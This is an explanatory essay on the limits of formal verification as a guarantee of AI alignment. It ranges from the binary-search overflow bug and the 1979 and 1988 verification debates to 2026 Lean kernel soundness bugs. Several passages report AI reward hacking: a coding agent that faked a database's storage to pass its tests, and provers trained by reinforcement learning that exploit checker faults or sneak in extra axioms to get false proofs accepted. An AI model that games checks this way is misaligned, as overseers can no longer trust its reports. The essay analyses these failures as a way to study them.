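# What a mathematical proof of alignment could and could not guarantee

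## What a proof about a machine says

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a computer system meets a precise statement of what it should do. Chip designers rely on it routinely, and engineers have applied it to compilers, operating systems and cloud services. Since the early 2000s, some researchers have hoped to use it to prove that an advanced AI system is safe, or that it is aligned, meaning that it pursues what its designers or users intend. Proof is attractive because no amount of testing covers every situation a capable system might meet. The difficulty is that a proof deals with mathematical objects, while an AI system is a program running on physical machines among people.

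### Theorems, models and specifications

A formal system has three parts: a language with exact rules for what counts as a formula, a set of starting formulas (the axioms), and rules for deriving new formulas from old ones. A proof is a finite chain of such derivations, and a theorem is the last line of a proof. Since every step is a matter of matching symbols against rules, a computer can check it. Proof assistants, such as Lean and Rocq, are programs for writing and checking these proofs. A proof assistant's kernel is the small part that decides whether to accept a proof.

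A proof about a program also requires a formal model and a specification. The model is a mathematical object that represents the program, the machine or its surroundings. The specification states precisely, in a formal language, what the system must or must not do. For binary search, a standard method for finding a value in a sorted list, the specification in Meyer's *Getting a Program Right (7)* is that the program's result is a valid position in the list if and only if the value is at that position. Testing can show that a program violates this specification by finding a single counterexample, but Meyer asks for a proof of compliance because a program that passes a million tests might fail the next one.

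Safety theorems about machines share the general form "under assumptions A, model M satisfies specification S." Logicians write "M satisfies S" as M ⊨ S. Jeannette Wing's *Trustworthy AI* (2020) gives this as the traditional form and notes that verifiers often add a model of the environment to make the assumptions explicit. If M is the code of a device driver, the environment might be a model of the operating system. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) describes a verifier as taking a system model, an environment model and a property, and returning yes or no, usually with a counterexample when the answer is no. A yes guarantees only that the property holds if the stated assumptions hold.

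A checker is sound if it accepts only claims that are true in the model, and complete if it can establish every such claim. Incompleteness is mostly a nuisance because some safe designs never get certified, but unsoundness is worse because the checker may certify a dangerous design. Both terms refer to the model, so a sound checker can still approve a system that fails in use.

The trusted base of a guarantee is everything it relies on without proof: the kernel, the compiler that translates the program for the machine, the runtime software, the hardware and the assumptions in A. The verification boundary separates the parts of a system that the proof covers from the parts it does not.

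### The midpoint of a binary search

Binary search keeps two markers, low and high, around the part of the list that could still contain the target value. On each pass it computes the midpoint, (low + high)/2 rounded down, compares the element there with the target, and discards the half that cannot contain the target. The usual proof relies on a loop invariant, a property that holds when the loop begins and that every pass preserves, much as in a proof by induction. Here the invariant is that the target, if it is in the list, lies between low and high.

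This works only if the midpoint lies between the markers, which is easy to prove for ordinary integers, however large. If low ≤ high, then 2·low ≤ low + high ≤ 2·high. Halving all three and rounding down gives low ≤ midpoint ≤ high.

Computers, however, often store integers in 32 bits, which can hold only values from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647. If low is 1.5 billion and high is 2 billion, both fit, but their sum, 3.5 billion, does not. In a language such as Java, the sum wraps around to −794,967,296, and half of that is −397,483,648 instead of the correct 1.75 billion. Lists have no negative positions, so the Java program stops with an error, while a C program may do anything.

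*Extra, Extra* (Bloch, 2006) reported this bug in the version that Jon Bentley had proved correct, and then tested, in the textbook *Programming Pearls*, where it had gone unnoticed for about two decades. Bloch had written the same line into Java's standard library, where it remained for nine years until it broke someone's program. The bug can appear only in lists of roughly a billion elements or more, which nobody expected to encounter in the 1980s.

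Bentley's reasoning about the midpoint was correct for the mathematical integers in the formal model, but the computer used 32-bit integers. Bentley seems to have known what the proof didn't cover. Meyer points out in an earlier column for Communications of the ACM that Bentley, in the original article, called the proof "still unfinished by some standards" and asked how one would rule out word overflow, the error that did occur.

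The fix is to compute low + (high − low)/2. With the same numbers, that is 1.5 billion plus half of 500 million, and no intermediate value leaves the 32-bit range. The two formulas are mathematically identical, but only the second meets its specification in a model with 32-bit integers. Anyone who had started from that model would have got stuck at the faulty line, whereas rechecking the old proof would never have exposed the fault. Bloch's first fix for C and C++ was also faulty. It still added two signed numbers before converting the result, and a reader pointed out that the C standard leaves the outcome of such an overflow undefined.

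The same thing can happen whenever a program relies on its language to define its arithmetic. *Software is Infrastructure* (Bernardi, Francalanza and colleagues, 2025) presents two almost identical factorial programs, one in OCaml and one in Haskell. Given the input 30, the Haskell program returns the correct 33-digit number and the OCaml program returns an unrelated 18-digit number. A proof that "this program computes factorials" therefore has to begin by specifying what the program's symbols do when a machine runs them.

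### From intention to world

Software engineers had a general account of these dependencies by the 1990s. Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson distinguished what people want to be true in the world, what the program must do, and the facts about the environment that connect the two. Zave's *Foundations of Requirements Engineering* traces the framework to a 1997 paper and a shorter reference model from 2000. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) condenses it into two formulas. The program must satisfy the specification (P ⊨ S), and the specification and the assumptions about the environment must together imply the requirement (S ∧ W ⊨ R).

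Suppose a hospital requires that a pump never give a patient more than 5 milligrams of a drug in an hour. The pump's program sends pulses to a motor and can't measure the dose in milligrams. If each pulse delivers at most 0.1 milligrams, then a specification of "no more than 50 pulses in any hour" is enough to meet the requirement, and one can prove that the program obeys it. If a nurse then loads a solution twice as strong, each pulse can deliver 0.2 milligrams, and the patient can receive 10 milligrams in an hour. Both theorems still hold, but the assumption about the dose per pulse is now false.

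Between what people intend and what happens there are thus several links, and a proof covers them very unevenly.

| Link | What has to be true | Does a proof cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Intention to specification | The specification demands what people meant | No |
| Specification to formal model of the program | Every behaviour of the model meets the specification | Yes, this is the theorem |
| Formal model to program | The model matches the code that will run | Partly, given a formal account of the programming language |
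| Program to machine | Compiler and hardware carry out the code faithfully | Partly; a verified compiler helps, the physical chip remains an assumption |
| Machine to world | The model of the environment omits nothing that matters | No |

The middle rows can be improved. An engineer who distrusts the compiler can verify it, which moves the boundary outwards, though the new theorem rests on its own assumptions about the layer below. This does not work at the two ends, the intention and the real environment. In *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) observe that intention has no authoritative written form, because writing it down only produces another requirement that may be wrong. The real environment is not a formula either. They conclude that a sound proof shows that the program meets the stated requirements in every situation the environment model admits,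 provided that the kernel and the rest of the trusted base are correct. The proof does not establish whether the requirements match the intention or whether the model matches the world.

Their main example has both faults. Someone asked an AI coding agent to speed up a key-value store, a simple kind of database. The agent's program raised throughput sixfold and passed every correctness test. The test values followed a predictable pattern, so instead of storing them, the program recalculated each one when a test read it. Nobody had written down that a database must keep what users put into it, and the test data included only values the program could predict. The program would also have passed a machine-checked proof against the same requirements and test environment.

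People who build verification tools for AI-written code describe the limits similarly. *claimcheck* (2026) notes that a verifier receives the specification but never the plain-language request behind it. *SWE-Proof* (2026), which tests whether language models can fix real software faults with machine-checked proofs, says there is no formal guarantee that the specification matches the informal intent, or that the formal objects match the real code they represent. It checks both with tests designed to expose mismatches, which is sensible but provides only ordinary empirical evidence.

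An inexact model of the environment can still be useful. If it is a sound over-approximation, meaning that it includes every outcome that can happen and possibly some that can't, then a proof that no outcome in the model is harmful also holds in reality. Verifiers of hardware and device drivers often use such models. Seshia and colleagues doubted that this approach would transfer easily to a self-driving car in rush-hour traffic, where it may be impossible even to list the relevant variables, and where a model broad enough to cover every possible outcome would raise too many false alarms to be useful.

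### What "provable" has meant in AI safety

Cryptographers were the first to run into trouble with the word "proof". In 1979 Michael Rabin proved that an attacker could undo his encryption only by factoring a very large number, and such systems came to be called "provably secure". *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don't Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness*, published in October 2013 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, discusses the case. Rabin's theorem assumed that factoring is hard, which nobody had proved. It also assumed too weak an attacker. Ron Rivest soon noticed that an attacker could break the encryption much more easily by tricking the user into decrypting a message the attacker had chosen.

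MIRI applied the lesson to its own subject, which it then called "Friendly AI", and argued that no AI system could be provably friendly in the strongest sense. One can never be certain that the formal specification captures everything people care about, or that the proof is free of errors. (Published proofs do contain errors fairly often, although according to Gwern Branwen's essay *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* the theorem is usually still true.) In MIRI's view, proofs complement testing and offer more confidence than one could otherwise have. Bentley's binary search doesn't fit either reason very well, because its specification and mathematics were both right. A full list would include a third reason, that the model used in the proof may not match the machine.

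The summary of the same statement begins "If we prove it correct, it might work" and adds that without a proof it definitely won't. MIRI gives no argument there for the second, bolder claim, but Eliezer Yudkowsky, the MIRI researcher whom critics often accused of promising "provably friendly" AI, argues for it in his writings. In a footnote, MIRI reports that it could not find Yudkowsky using that phrase, and suggests that any such remark probably concerned proofs about an AI's internal structure, not its behaviour in the physical world. A year later MIRI added passages that a reader had found. In 2008 Yudkowsky had written of "provably correct Friendly AI" without explaining it, and had described a mind that modifies itself in "provably correct or provably noncatastrophic" steps.

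If an AI rewrites its own code ten thousand times, with an independent 0.1% chance of corrupting its goals each time, the chance that its goals survive is 0.999 to the power 10,000, or about 1 in 22,000. Testing each new version would still leave some chance of corruption at every rewrite. By contrast, Yudkowsky argued in a 2005 message, which MIRI quotes, that a very long proof deserves as much trust as a short one, provided the axioms are consistent, because the extra steps add no separate chances of failure. In the 2013 introduction to the draft paper *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, Yudkowsky gives this as the reason for interest in proof and disowns any "chimera of absolute safety-feeling". He also concedes that the paper's content is "very far off from how a realistic AI would work".

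The argument is good but limited. Proof removes the separate risk at each step by resting every step on the same premises, so if one premise is false, all ten thousand rewrites can go wrong together. Yudkowsky did state that the premises must be true. The 2013 text requires axioms that are true of the thing they describe, and an earlier message, Yudkowsky (2005), in *Technical definitions of FAI*, makes assurance depend on the starting code, the starting data and chips that behave as their designer said. These premises all concern events inside a computer. The later proposals of Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, and of David Dalrymple and colleagues, aim to prove things about what AI systems do outside the computer, and so need many more premises.

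### The arithmetic of a conditional guarantee

How much does a false premise matter? Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out the answer for scientific estimates of rare catastrophes, and it carries over directly. Let A now be the claim that everything behind the guarantee holds: the proof is sound, the specification says what was meant, and the model fits the machine and the world. The theorem then gives P(harm | A), the probability of harm if A is true. The people affected care about P(harm), and the two are related by

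P(harm) = P(harm | A) × P(A) + P(harm | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose the proof bounds the risk at one in a billion, there is a 1% chance that A is false, and there is a 10% chance of harm if it is. The first term is then just under 0.000000001 and the second is 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, so the total is about one in a thousand, a million times the figure in the theorem. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for any AI system. In this example, halving the chance that A is false would roughly halve the total risk, while improving the theorem until it excluded harm altogether would barely change it.

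Ord and colleagues use lower numbers of their own, one in a thousand for both the chance of a flaw and the chance of disaster given a flaw, and still get a risk a thousand times higher than the original one in a billion. They also note that a flawed argument can overstate a danger as well as understate it, but that when the stated risk is already close to zero, almost any correction raises it.

"Probing the Improbable" distinguishes three ways an argument can fail: the background theory may be inadequate, the model may be inadequate, or the calculation may be wrong. One safety analysis for a particle collider needed about 30 steps, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each would give a 0.3% chance that the whole analysis was unsound, far more than the risk it reported. Machine-checked proof is very good at removing calculation errors, but it does much less to fix an inadequate theory or model.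 The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw in the model behind its safety case. The analysis took the Earth's survival so far as evidence of safety, although observers could only find themselves on a planet that had survived.

Some chance of a false premise always remains, but Ord and colleagues do not think this makes the situation hopeless, because a second argument may hold even if the first fails. If an independent safeguard also has a 1% chance of failing, both fail together once in 10,000 cases, and with the same 10% chance of harm, the total in the example drops from one in a thousand to about one in a hundred thousand. This calculation depends on the safeguards being independent, and two proofs that share a specification or a model of the world also share its mistakes.

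## Whether the proof itself can be trusted

The theorem behind a guarantee may be false if its proof contains a mistake. Mathematicians catch such mistakes by reading each other's work, but a proof about a program can run to thousands of pages that nobody wants to read. In the late 1970s this led to a dispute over whether anyone should believe such proofs.

### The argument of 1979

*Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979) describes how mathematicians come to accept a theorem. Someone with a new proof explains it to a colleague, circulates a draft and sends it to referees. Readers who believe it restate it in their own terms, generalise it, use it in other proofs and connect it with other fields. After enough of this, the community treats the theorem as true. Publication alone counts for much less. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours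 suffice for any map was accepted for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the flaw. In another case, an American and a Japanese group produced proofs of contradictory results about the same topological object. They exchanged proofs, but neither group could find the other's error. The Japanese group backed down only when a third group's proof supported the American result.

Program proofs, in this view, can't go through any such process because they are long but shallow. A 300-line program might need a 20,000-line verification, which nobody would sketch on a napkin or read for pleasure. Nobody would reuse it either, because working software changes all the time and a proof for one version may not hold for the next. People would therefore have to accept the verification on blind faith or not believe it at all. De Millo and colleagues also thought that fully automatic verifiers were "out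 of the question", and that even if one were built, it would never return "VERIFIED" for a real program, since every large program has faults.

The argument holds only if the social process is what justifies belief in a theorem, program proofs cannot go through that process, and nothing else can justify belief in its place.

Leslie Lamport, then at SRI International, attacked De Millo and colleagues' account of mathematics in a letter published that November in Communications of the ACM's *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs*. A theorem, he wrote, either can or cannot be derived from a set of axioms, and he did not believe that "a general election" should decide which. He compared a program that has not been shown to be correct to a conjecture. The two sides were partly addressing different questions, since De Millo and colleagues explained how mathematicians become confident, while Lamport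 was concerned with what makes a theorem correct. Confidence does not guarantee correctness, as Kempe's readers showed when they were confident for eleven years about a proof that was wrong.

Thirty years later, Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan (2009), in *Social processes, program verification and all that*, distinguished between using a proof to explain to other mathematicians why a statement is true and using it to certify that the statement is true. A computer can check the certificate, but only people can understand the explanation. There is also a limit to how large a proof people can check. When Thomas Hales submitted a proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, the reviewers worked on it for three years and reported that they believed it but could not check it thoroughly, because so much of it was low-level computation. Hales then set out to check it with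 a proof assistant.

W. D. Maurer of George Washington University replied at length to the claim that program proofs are unreadable, in a letter published beside Lamport's. Maurer described a colleague who could not see why an eleven-line sorting program ever stops. The program moves an index I up and down a list of 100 numbers, swapping neighbours that are out of order. Maurer later worked out the reason and went back to explain it. If U is the number of pairs, adjacent or not, that are out of order, then 2U − I + 99 is never negative. It falls by 1 on each pass without a swap and by 1 or 3 on each pass with one. A whole number can't keep falling forever without going below zero, so the program must stop.

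De Millo and colleagues answered that this helped their case. Maurer had enjoyed the problem because the algorithm was compact and interesting, and they doubted that he would brood the same way over a report-writing program buried in somebody's accounting package. They were surely right, because the formal proofs behind large systems are still boring.

Researchers have disagreed about whether the length of formal proofs makes them impossible. De Millo and colleagues cited a result that a computer able to decide every statement of up to a thousand bits in some simple theory would have to fill the observable universe. Maurer pointed out that one can prove a great many statements without being able to decide all of them. A formal proof can also cite earlier theorems instead of returning to the axioms each time, and a verifier can prove each subroutine once and rely on that result wherever a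 program calls it. Asperti and colleagues accept that some short statements have only enormous proofs, since no logical system has a limit on how much longer the shortest proof can be than the statement. But they note that programmers already write and maintain very long texts in strictly formal languages, and most of the time the programs work. By 2009 there were machine-checked proofs about optimising compilers and parts of operating systems.

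### Checking without reading

The remaining claim is that nothing can replace the human reader. Maurer answered it with an analogy to compilers. People trust a compiler without reading the machine code it produces, and he hoped they would one day be able to trust verifiers in the same way. The obvious objection is that a verifier is also a large program with its own faults.

Robin Milner's group in Edinburgh had already found a way to make most of those faults harmless. Paulson (2012), in *LCF + Logical Frameworks = Isabelle*, quotes the preface to their manual for the Edinburgh LCF system, which came out in the same year as the critique. LCF had a special data type for theorems, and only the rules of inference, implemented in a small protected core called the kernel, could create a value of that type. One rule takes the theorems "A implies B" and "A" and returns the theorem "B". A user can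 write a search program of any complexity on top of these rules. If the search program has a bug, it may run forever or give up, but it can't produce a false theorem, because every theorem still has to come from the kernel.

Lean and Rocq use a variant of this design. Each proposition is a type, as "integer" is a type in programming, and a proof of the proposition is an expression of that type. Logicians call this the Curry–Howard correspondence. For example, a proof of "A implies B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. Checking a proof therefore means checking that an expression has the right type, which compilers do routinely. The outer layers of Lean turn what the user writes into one of these expressions, and the kernel then checks it. The expression can be saved to a file, so someone else can check it with a different program.

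When a kernel checks proofs, the social process of scrutiny mostly moves from the proofs to the kernel. Nobody reads the proofs, but people can read the kernel, argue about it, reimplement it and use it on thousands of unrelated theorems. This is roughly what De Millo and colleagues said a piece of mathematics needs to be believable.

A kernel applies the same rules to every lemma in a proof, and Yudkowsky's 2005 argument for trusting a very long proof as much as a short one relies on this. The argument also requires the kernel to be sound and the axioms to be consistent. If the kernel has a fault, a longer proof has more chances to trigger it, and a prover that searches for the fault needs to find it only once.

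### The fall in the cost of proof

In 1979 Maurer offered to prove a two-page cheque-writing program correct for about $10,000, and admitted that this was not cost-effective. Proof remained expensive for decades. In 2008 Hales wrote that, by the standard benchmark, converting one printed page of textbook mathematics into machine-checked form took a week's work, or $150 at an outsourced wage. Cook writes in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* that the work was "excruciatingly tedious" until very recently.

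AI systems now do most of it. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* reports that in August 2026 a team of agents running its model Claude produced the first complete machine-checked proof of that theorem, in 11 days and with about six billion output tokens (words or pieces of words). Andrew Wiles's original proof is 129 pages long and would have taken two and a half years to formalise at Hales's rate, not counting the literature it depends on. A community project to formalise the theorem, led by Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, began in 2024 and was expected to take years more. According to Anthropic's companion document, *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, people wrote only one line of the new Lean code, the statement of the theorem.

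Smaller formalisations no longer need a laboratory's budget. Anthropic's researchers also formalised Vinogradov's theorem, that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes, in three days on three personal subscriptions. *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, an earlier account from the formal methods company Galois, put the price of useful help with such proofs at $20 to $100 a month, though an expert still had to manage the work then. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, observed in September that nobody needs to write Lean code by hand any more, and that the Fermat proof had "hardly caused a stir".

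The 1979 forecast was therefore wrong about what would be feasible. De Millo and colleagues expected the amount of formal detail to defeat any large verification. They also expected changing software to make even a successful verification pointless, since a researcher might spend two or three years on a proof that the next revision invalidated. Both objections assumed that proofs would keep taking years of human labour. The Fermat proof also contradicts their view that nobody would ever build on somebody else's formal proof. It builds on Mathlib, Lean's community library, and adapts 106 files from two other projects. Buzzard thinks such AI-written proofs are now robust enough for others to build on.

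They were right that nobody would read the result. The Fermat proof has 13 million lines, or about 370,000 pages at 35 lines to the page. Nearly all of it serves to certify the theorem, and very little explains it. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports Buzzard as saying that we learn nothing about mathematics from it. That would matter little for a safety guarantee, as long as the proof is valid. But the person who wrote a formal proof in 1979 at least understood it and wanted it to be right. When an AI writes the proof, nobody may understand it, and we have to rely almost entirely on the checker.

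### Proofs of False

The worst fault a proof assistant can have is a kernel that accepts a proof of False, the proposition that is never true. In ordinary logic everything follows from a contradiction, so anyone with a proof of False can prove any statement. Such faults are not rare. In January 2026 the public fault list of the proof assistant Agda had 83 entries labelled "false", nine of them still open. In March 2026 Tristan Stérin, using Claude, found seven proofs of False in Rocq and none in Lean's official kernel.

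Lean had a clean record until July. The release notes of Lean (2026) for 22 July describe a kernel fault that Patrick Hulin found with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Exploiting it required a malicious metaprogram, which is code that runs while Lean processes a file and can alter how Lean treats that file. The metaprogram also had to run in the same process as the kernel, where it could already cheat in cruder ways.

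Three days later Ramana Kumar knowingly published a bogus disproof of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will always reach 1. Nobody had found an exception. Kumar's proof, produced with AI assistance, passed both Lean's kernel and nanoda, an independent checker written in another programming language.

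*Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, by skybrian, reproduces long passages from a postmortem that the Lean developers later published. The bug was in how the kernel handled inductive types, which are defined by listing the ways to build their members. For example, a natural number is either zero or the successor of another natural number. When such a definition nests one type inside another, the kernel generates an auxiliary type. If the inner type had a parameter that its definition never used, the auxiliary type omitted that parameter, and the kernel never checked the expression the user had supplied for it. Kumar's proof supplied an ill-formed expression for such a parameter.

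Nanoda did check the expression that Lean's kernel skipped. But an older version of nanoda had an unrelated fault that made it wrongly accept expressions of exactly this kind. When an expression extracted one component of a structure, that version did not verify the name of the structure's type. Kumar believed the timing was a coincidence, but could not rule out that the AI model had seen the public report of the nanoda fault.

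On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the proof to a short proof of False and reported it, and the developers pushed a fix an hour later. The nanoda fault had already been public, and fixed, for a week. The developers classed the error as an implementation bug, not a flaw in Lean's underlying logic. Only a metaprogram that passed the definition directly to the kernel could trigger it. Lean's outer layers would have rejected the same definition if Kumar had written it in ordinary Lean, so a mathematician was very unlikely to hit the fault by accident.

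A proof checker can also be attacked outside its kernel. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a fault in Lean that the security company found in September, again with GPT-5.6. Lean lets users settle some questions by compiling a program and running it, which is much faster than working through the computation in the kernel. When asked to cut a short slice out of a piece of text at an extremely distant position, Lean's logical definition gave an empty text, while the compiled code returned the whole original. Each answer could be proved by one of the two methods, which produced a contradiction, and a few lines were enough to turn that contradiction into a "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem. Lean's developers merged a fix for the memory-safety part of the fault about three hours after the report and repaired the remaining mismatch within five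 days.

A user could have detected this trick by having Lean list the axioms the theorem depends on. The list contained an extra entry, which showed that the proof relied on the compiler being correct. Anthropic's proof of the same theorem relies only on Lean's three standard axioms.

These episodes make a fair case for using several checkers, provided they are independent. The postmortem notes that the Collatz proof needed separate faults in two programs, and that an up-to-date nanoda would have rejected it. A third checker, lean4lean, shared the official kernel's fault because its code for inductive types was ported from that kernel. Lean's release notes for a later version list more kernel faults, some of which affect users who check exported proofs without also running a tool like nanoda. Using a different proof assistant with a different logic gives even more independence. *Formal Verification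 of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, July 2026) uses Isabelle to verify an AI-assisted result that other people had already checked in Lean. *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a post about the Collatz affair on Lawrence Paulson's blog Machine Logic, notes that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too.

Multiplying the failure rates of independent safeguards makes sense only when the failures are accidental, and Kumar's proof deliberately exploited two faults. Against a prover that does this, the risk depends on whether any expression exists that all the checkers wrongly accept, and how hard it is to find. More checkers still help, since each adds a condition that a forged proof must meet, but nobody can quantify how much.

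### Provers rewarded for acceptance

Companies train AI models to write proofs by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many problems and the training process strengthens whatever earned a reward. Lean is useful for this because it checks every attempt automatically. But the model is rewarded for anything Lean accepts. A genuine proof solves one problem, and only if the statement is true, whereas a way of proving False solves every problem in the training set. If the model happens to find such a trick, training will reinforce it.

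"Lies, damned lies, and proofs", an essay from January 2026, argues that interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust. People who use proof assistants have normally assumed that whoever wrote the proof was honest. An AI prover may add an axiom that makes the theorem easy to prove but the result useless for its purpose. It may also use a built-in way to bypass the checks. For example, ACL2, a proof assistant built on the programming language Lisp, lets users mark code as trusted, and the essay includes an ACL2 proof that 1 + 1 = 3 which works by changing what "+" means. Lean's metaprograms can do similar things. The prover may also exploit a fault that lets it prove False. Separately, a proof may be correct but prove the wrong statement, a danger no checker can remove. The essay's writers work on formal verification themselves, and put their hopes in hardened proof kernels and better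 ways of writing specifications.

One reader replied that Lean's weakness reflected a lack of effort by its developers rather than any deep difficulty, then noticed that Lean already had a tool for the purpose, called comparator. The user states the theorem in a trusted file. Comparator runs the untrusted proof in a sandbox, exports the finished expressions as inert text, and checks that text against the trusted statement, so the prover's code never runs where the checking happens. The Fermat proof passed both comparator and nanoda. But comparator still relies on a kernel, and according to Lean's notice of 28 July, the Collatz fault was exploitable even through comparator.

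Later in 2026, in *Can You Hear the Shape of a Lean Soundness Bug*, Max von Hippel, a formal-methods researcher with a background in security, bet $256 that within a year somebody would publish an AI-generated Lean proof that passed comparator and fooled experts. His co-author Thomas, who writes and reviews Lean metaprograms at the Mathlib Initiative, took the other side. For von Hippel to win, at least two experienced Lean programmers must examine and discuss the proof, and at least 48 hours must pass before anyone finds the flaw, which may be a fault in Lean or a subtly wrong statement. Von Hippel thinks the Collatz proof would not have counted, because anyone who reviewed it could see that it cheated, as could Claude.

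Von Hippel and Thomas both expect more soundness bugs, and both expect AI provers to exploit them, but they disagree about how easy the exploits will be to detect. Von Hippel thinks detection will be hard because reinforcement learning keeps producing models that cheat, and clever code can be very hard to read. Thomas argues that forged proofs break easily under inspection. Lean offers many ways to inspect an expression, and a forgery that gets past the kernel is likely to fail some other test, as the Collatz definition did as soon as someone wrote it out as ordinary source code. Tampering also requires a few conspicuous commands, which an auditor can search for.

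Thomas's case is convincing for a short proof of a famous conjecture. It is less convincing for a small exploit inside a very large proof, which Thomas concedes would be "a completely different story", since language models can easily produce 100 million lines. The bet also concerns claims that experts are likely to doubt. They examined the Collatz proof closely because hardly anyone believed its conclusion. A company would want to believe a proof that its new AI system was safe, and perhaps nobody outside the company would read it.

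De Millo and colleagues similarly worried that designers who are sure a system can't fail will remove the safeguards that would have limited the damage. They called this the Titanic effect. Their example was Euclid, a programming language whose designers made no special provision for handling runtime errors because they expected every Euclid program to be verified.

The two bettors also worry that if a model learns during training to get false proofs past a kernel, and past any other AI systems watching it, it may learn to deceive people too. They note that OpenAI has reported several soundness bugs to Lean's developers, and that it is unclear whether researchers searched for these bugs or models found them while cheating in training. Trainers could test for cheating by mixing in statements they know to be false, since a prover could succeed on one only by cheating. This would catch a model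 that cheats indiscriminately, though perhaps not one that recognises the false statements.

A more ambitious remedy is to prove the checker correct. Kumar's company uses Candle, a verified proof checker that Kumar co-wrote, and von Hippel describes the Collatz stunt as part of its launch. The lean4lean project aims to produce a verified kernel for Lean, but has yet to formalise some parts, including inductive types, the source of the July fault. A proof about a checker must also be checked, but the same small program can then be used for every later proof, and people can examine it closely. A verified checker still runs on a physical computer. Von Hippel mentions Rowhammer, an attack in which a program reads the same rows of memory so rapidly that bits flip in neighbouring rows, and can imagine an innocent-looking proof step that corrupts the checker's memory in this way.

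## Whether a theorem can be about a physical machine

Even a flawless checker confirms only that a theorem holds in a formal model, but the program runs on a physical computer. In September 1988 James Fetzer, a philosopher at the University of Minnesota, argued that no proof about the model can guarantee what the physical machine will do. His article, *Program verification*, concluded that a completely reliable method of guaranteeing how programs perform "is not even a theoretical possibility". It appeared in Communications of the ACM, which had published De Millo, Lipton and Perlis's critique nine years earlier, and the journal was still printing letters about Fetzer's article the following summer.

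### Fetzer's argument

Fetzer was attacking a view he found in the work of Tony Hoare, one of the founders of program verification. The University at Buffalo's *Can Programs Be Verified?* (2012), a reading list on the dispute, quotes Hoare's claim that programming is "an exact science". In principle, Hoare wrote, one can work out every consequence of running a program in a given environment from its text, by deduction alone. Fetzer's case against this has five steps:

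1. Deduction relates statements. It shows that if certain premises are true, a conclusion must be true as well.
2. An algorithm is an abstract object. Premises about it can be true by definition, so a proof can settle what it does.
3. A program running on a computer is a causal process, in which voltages change and memory cells gain and lose charge.
4. People learn how causal processes behave from experience, which never gives certainty.
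5. Any proof about a running program therefore needs a premise that rests on experience, and the conclusion is no more certain than that premise.

One can prove from the rules of arithmetic, for example, that an algorithm returns 4 when given 2 and 2. To prove that a particular computer will display 4, one must also assume that its adder works, that its memory keeps its contents and that its power stays on. Fetzer called proofs about abstract objects "absolute" verification and proofs that depend on empirical premises "relative" verification.

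One can draw from this the modest conclusion that no proof makes it certain how a physical machine will behave, or the strong conclusion that program verification is misconceived and people should stop attempting it. Fetzer wavered between them. Three critics, Bevier, Smith and Young, summarised his article as concluding that there is little to gain and much to lose from fruitless efforts to guarantee reliability. Fetzer called their summary reasonable, as long as its opening premise, that verification aims at a guarantee, described what proponents of verification believed. But in reply to other critics, he denied having called verification useless and said only that nobody should pursue it in the false belief that it can guarantee performance.

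The strong conclusion also requires the premise that a guarantee resting on empirical assumptions is worth little. Engineers would have to reject that premise, since they use measured strengths of steel to calculate whether a bridge will stand.

### The replies

Ten computer scientists, including David Gries and Nancy Leveson, answered Fetzer in March 1989 with a letter headed *Editorial Process Verification*. They wrote that he had invented the goal of an absolute guarantee and had cited nobody who claimed it. They also pointed to verified compilers, operating systems and hardware, which they thought he had never heard of, and called the article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous". Fetzer replied that the goal appeared in the writings of Hoare and Edsger Dijkstra, and that running compilers and hardware are physical systems too.

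In their letter, the ten accepted the modest conclusion and denied only that anyone had disputed it. Both sides were partly right about this. Hoare did write in 1986 that computers "are mathematical machines", but Richard Dudley, a mathematician at MIT, pointed out that Hoare's next paragraph began with "However" and admitted that all the actual evidence was against these principles. The ten were less justified in suggesting that nobody made the stronger claim, because companies were already advertising a microprocessor as proved correct. They even recommended a technical report on that chip in which Cohn cautioned readers against using the word "verification" carelessly.

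The logician Jon Barwise gave a more useful answer in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989). Barwise treated verification as applied mathematics, in which theorems about a model carry over to the real thing as far as the model fits. Usually nobody can prove that the model fits, but there can be good evidence that it does. Barwise used the name "Fallacy of Identification" for forgetting the difference between the two. The article had left out Hoare's words "in any given environment", and when Dudley quoted them, Barwise replied that they were ambiguous. If they mean the real environment, Fetzer is right that the proof is impossible, but if they mean a mathematical model of it, the proof is possible and is only as useful as the model's fit with reality.

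This doesn't undermine the modest conclusion, but it removes most of the support for the strong one, since nobody thinks celestial mechanics is pointless because astronomers can't prove where a satellite will be. Barwise added that models of computers are better than most, because people built the computers and understand them. The comparison is weak in one respect, as Barwise noted, because a slightly wrong model gives slightly wrong answers only if the thing it describes is continuous enough, and programs are not. An error of a millimetre rarely brings down a bridge, but one wrong bit can make a program grant access it should refuse. Circuit designers compensate by making each component tolerate small errors, so that a voltage slightly too low still counts as a 1. A digital model therefore tends to fit a chip exactly until something pushes a component past its tolerance, after which the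 model may be badly wrong.

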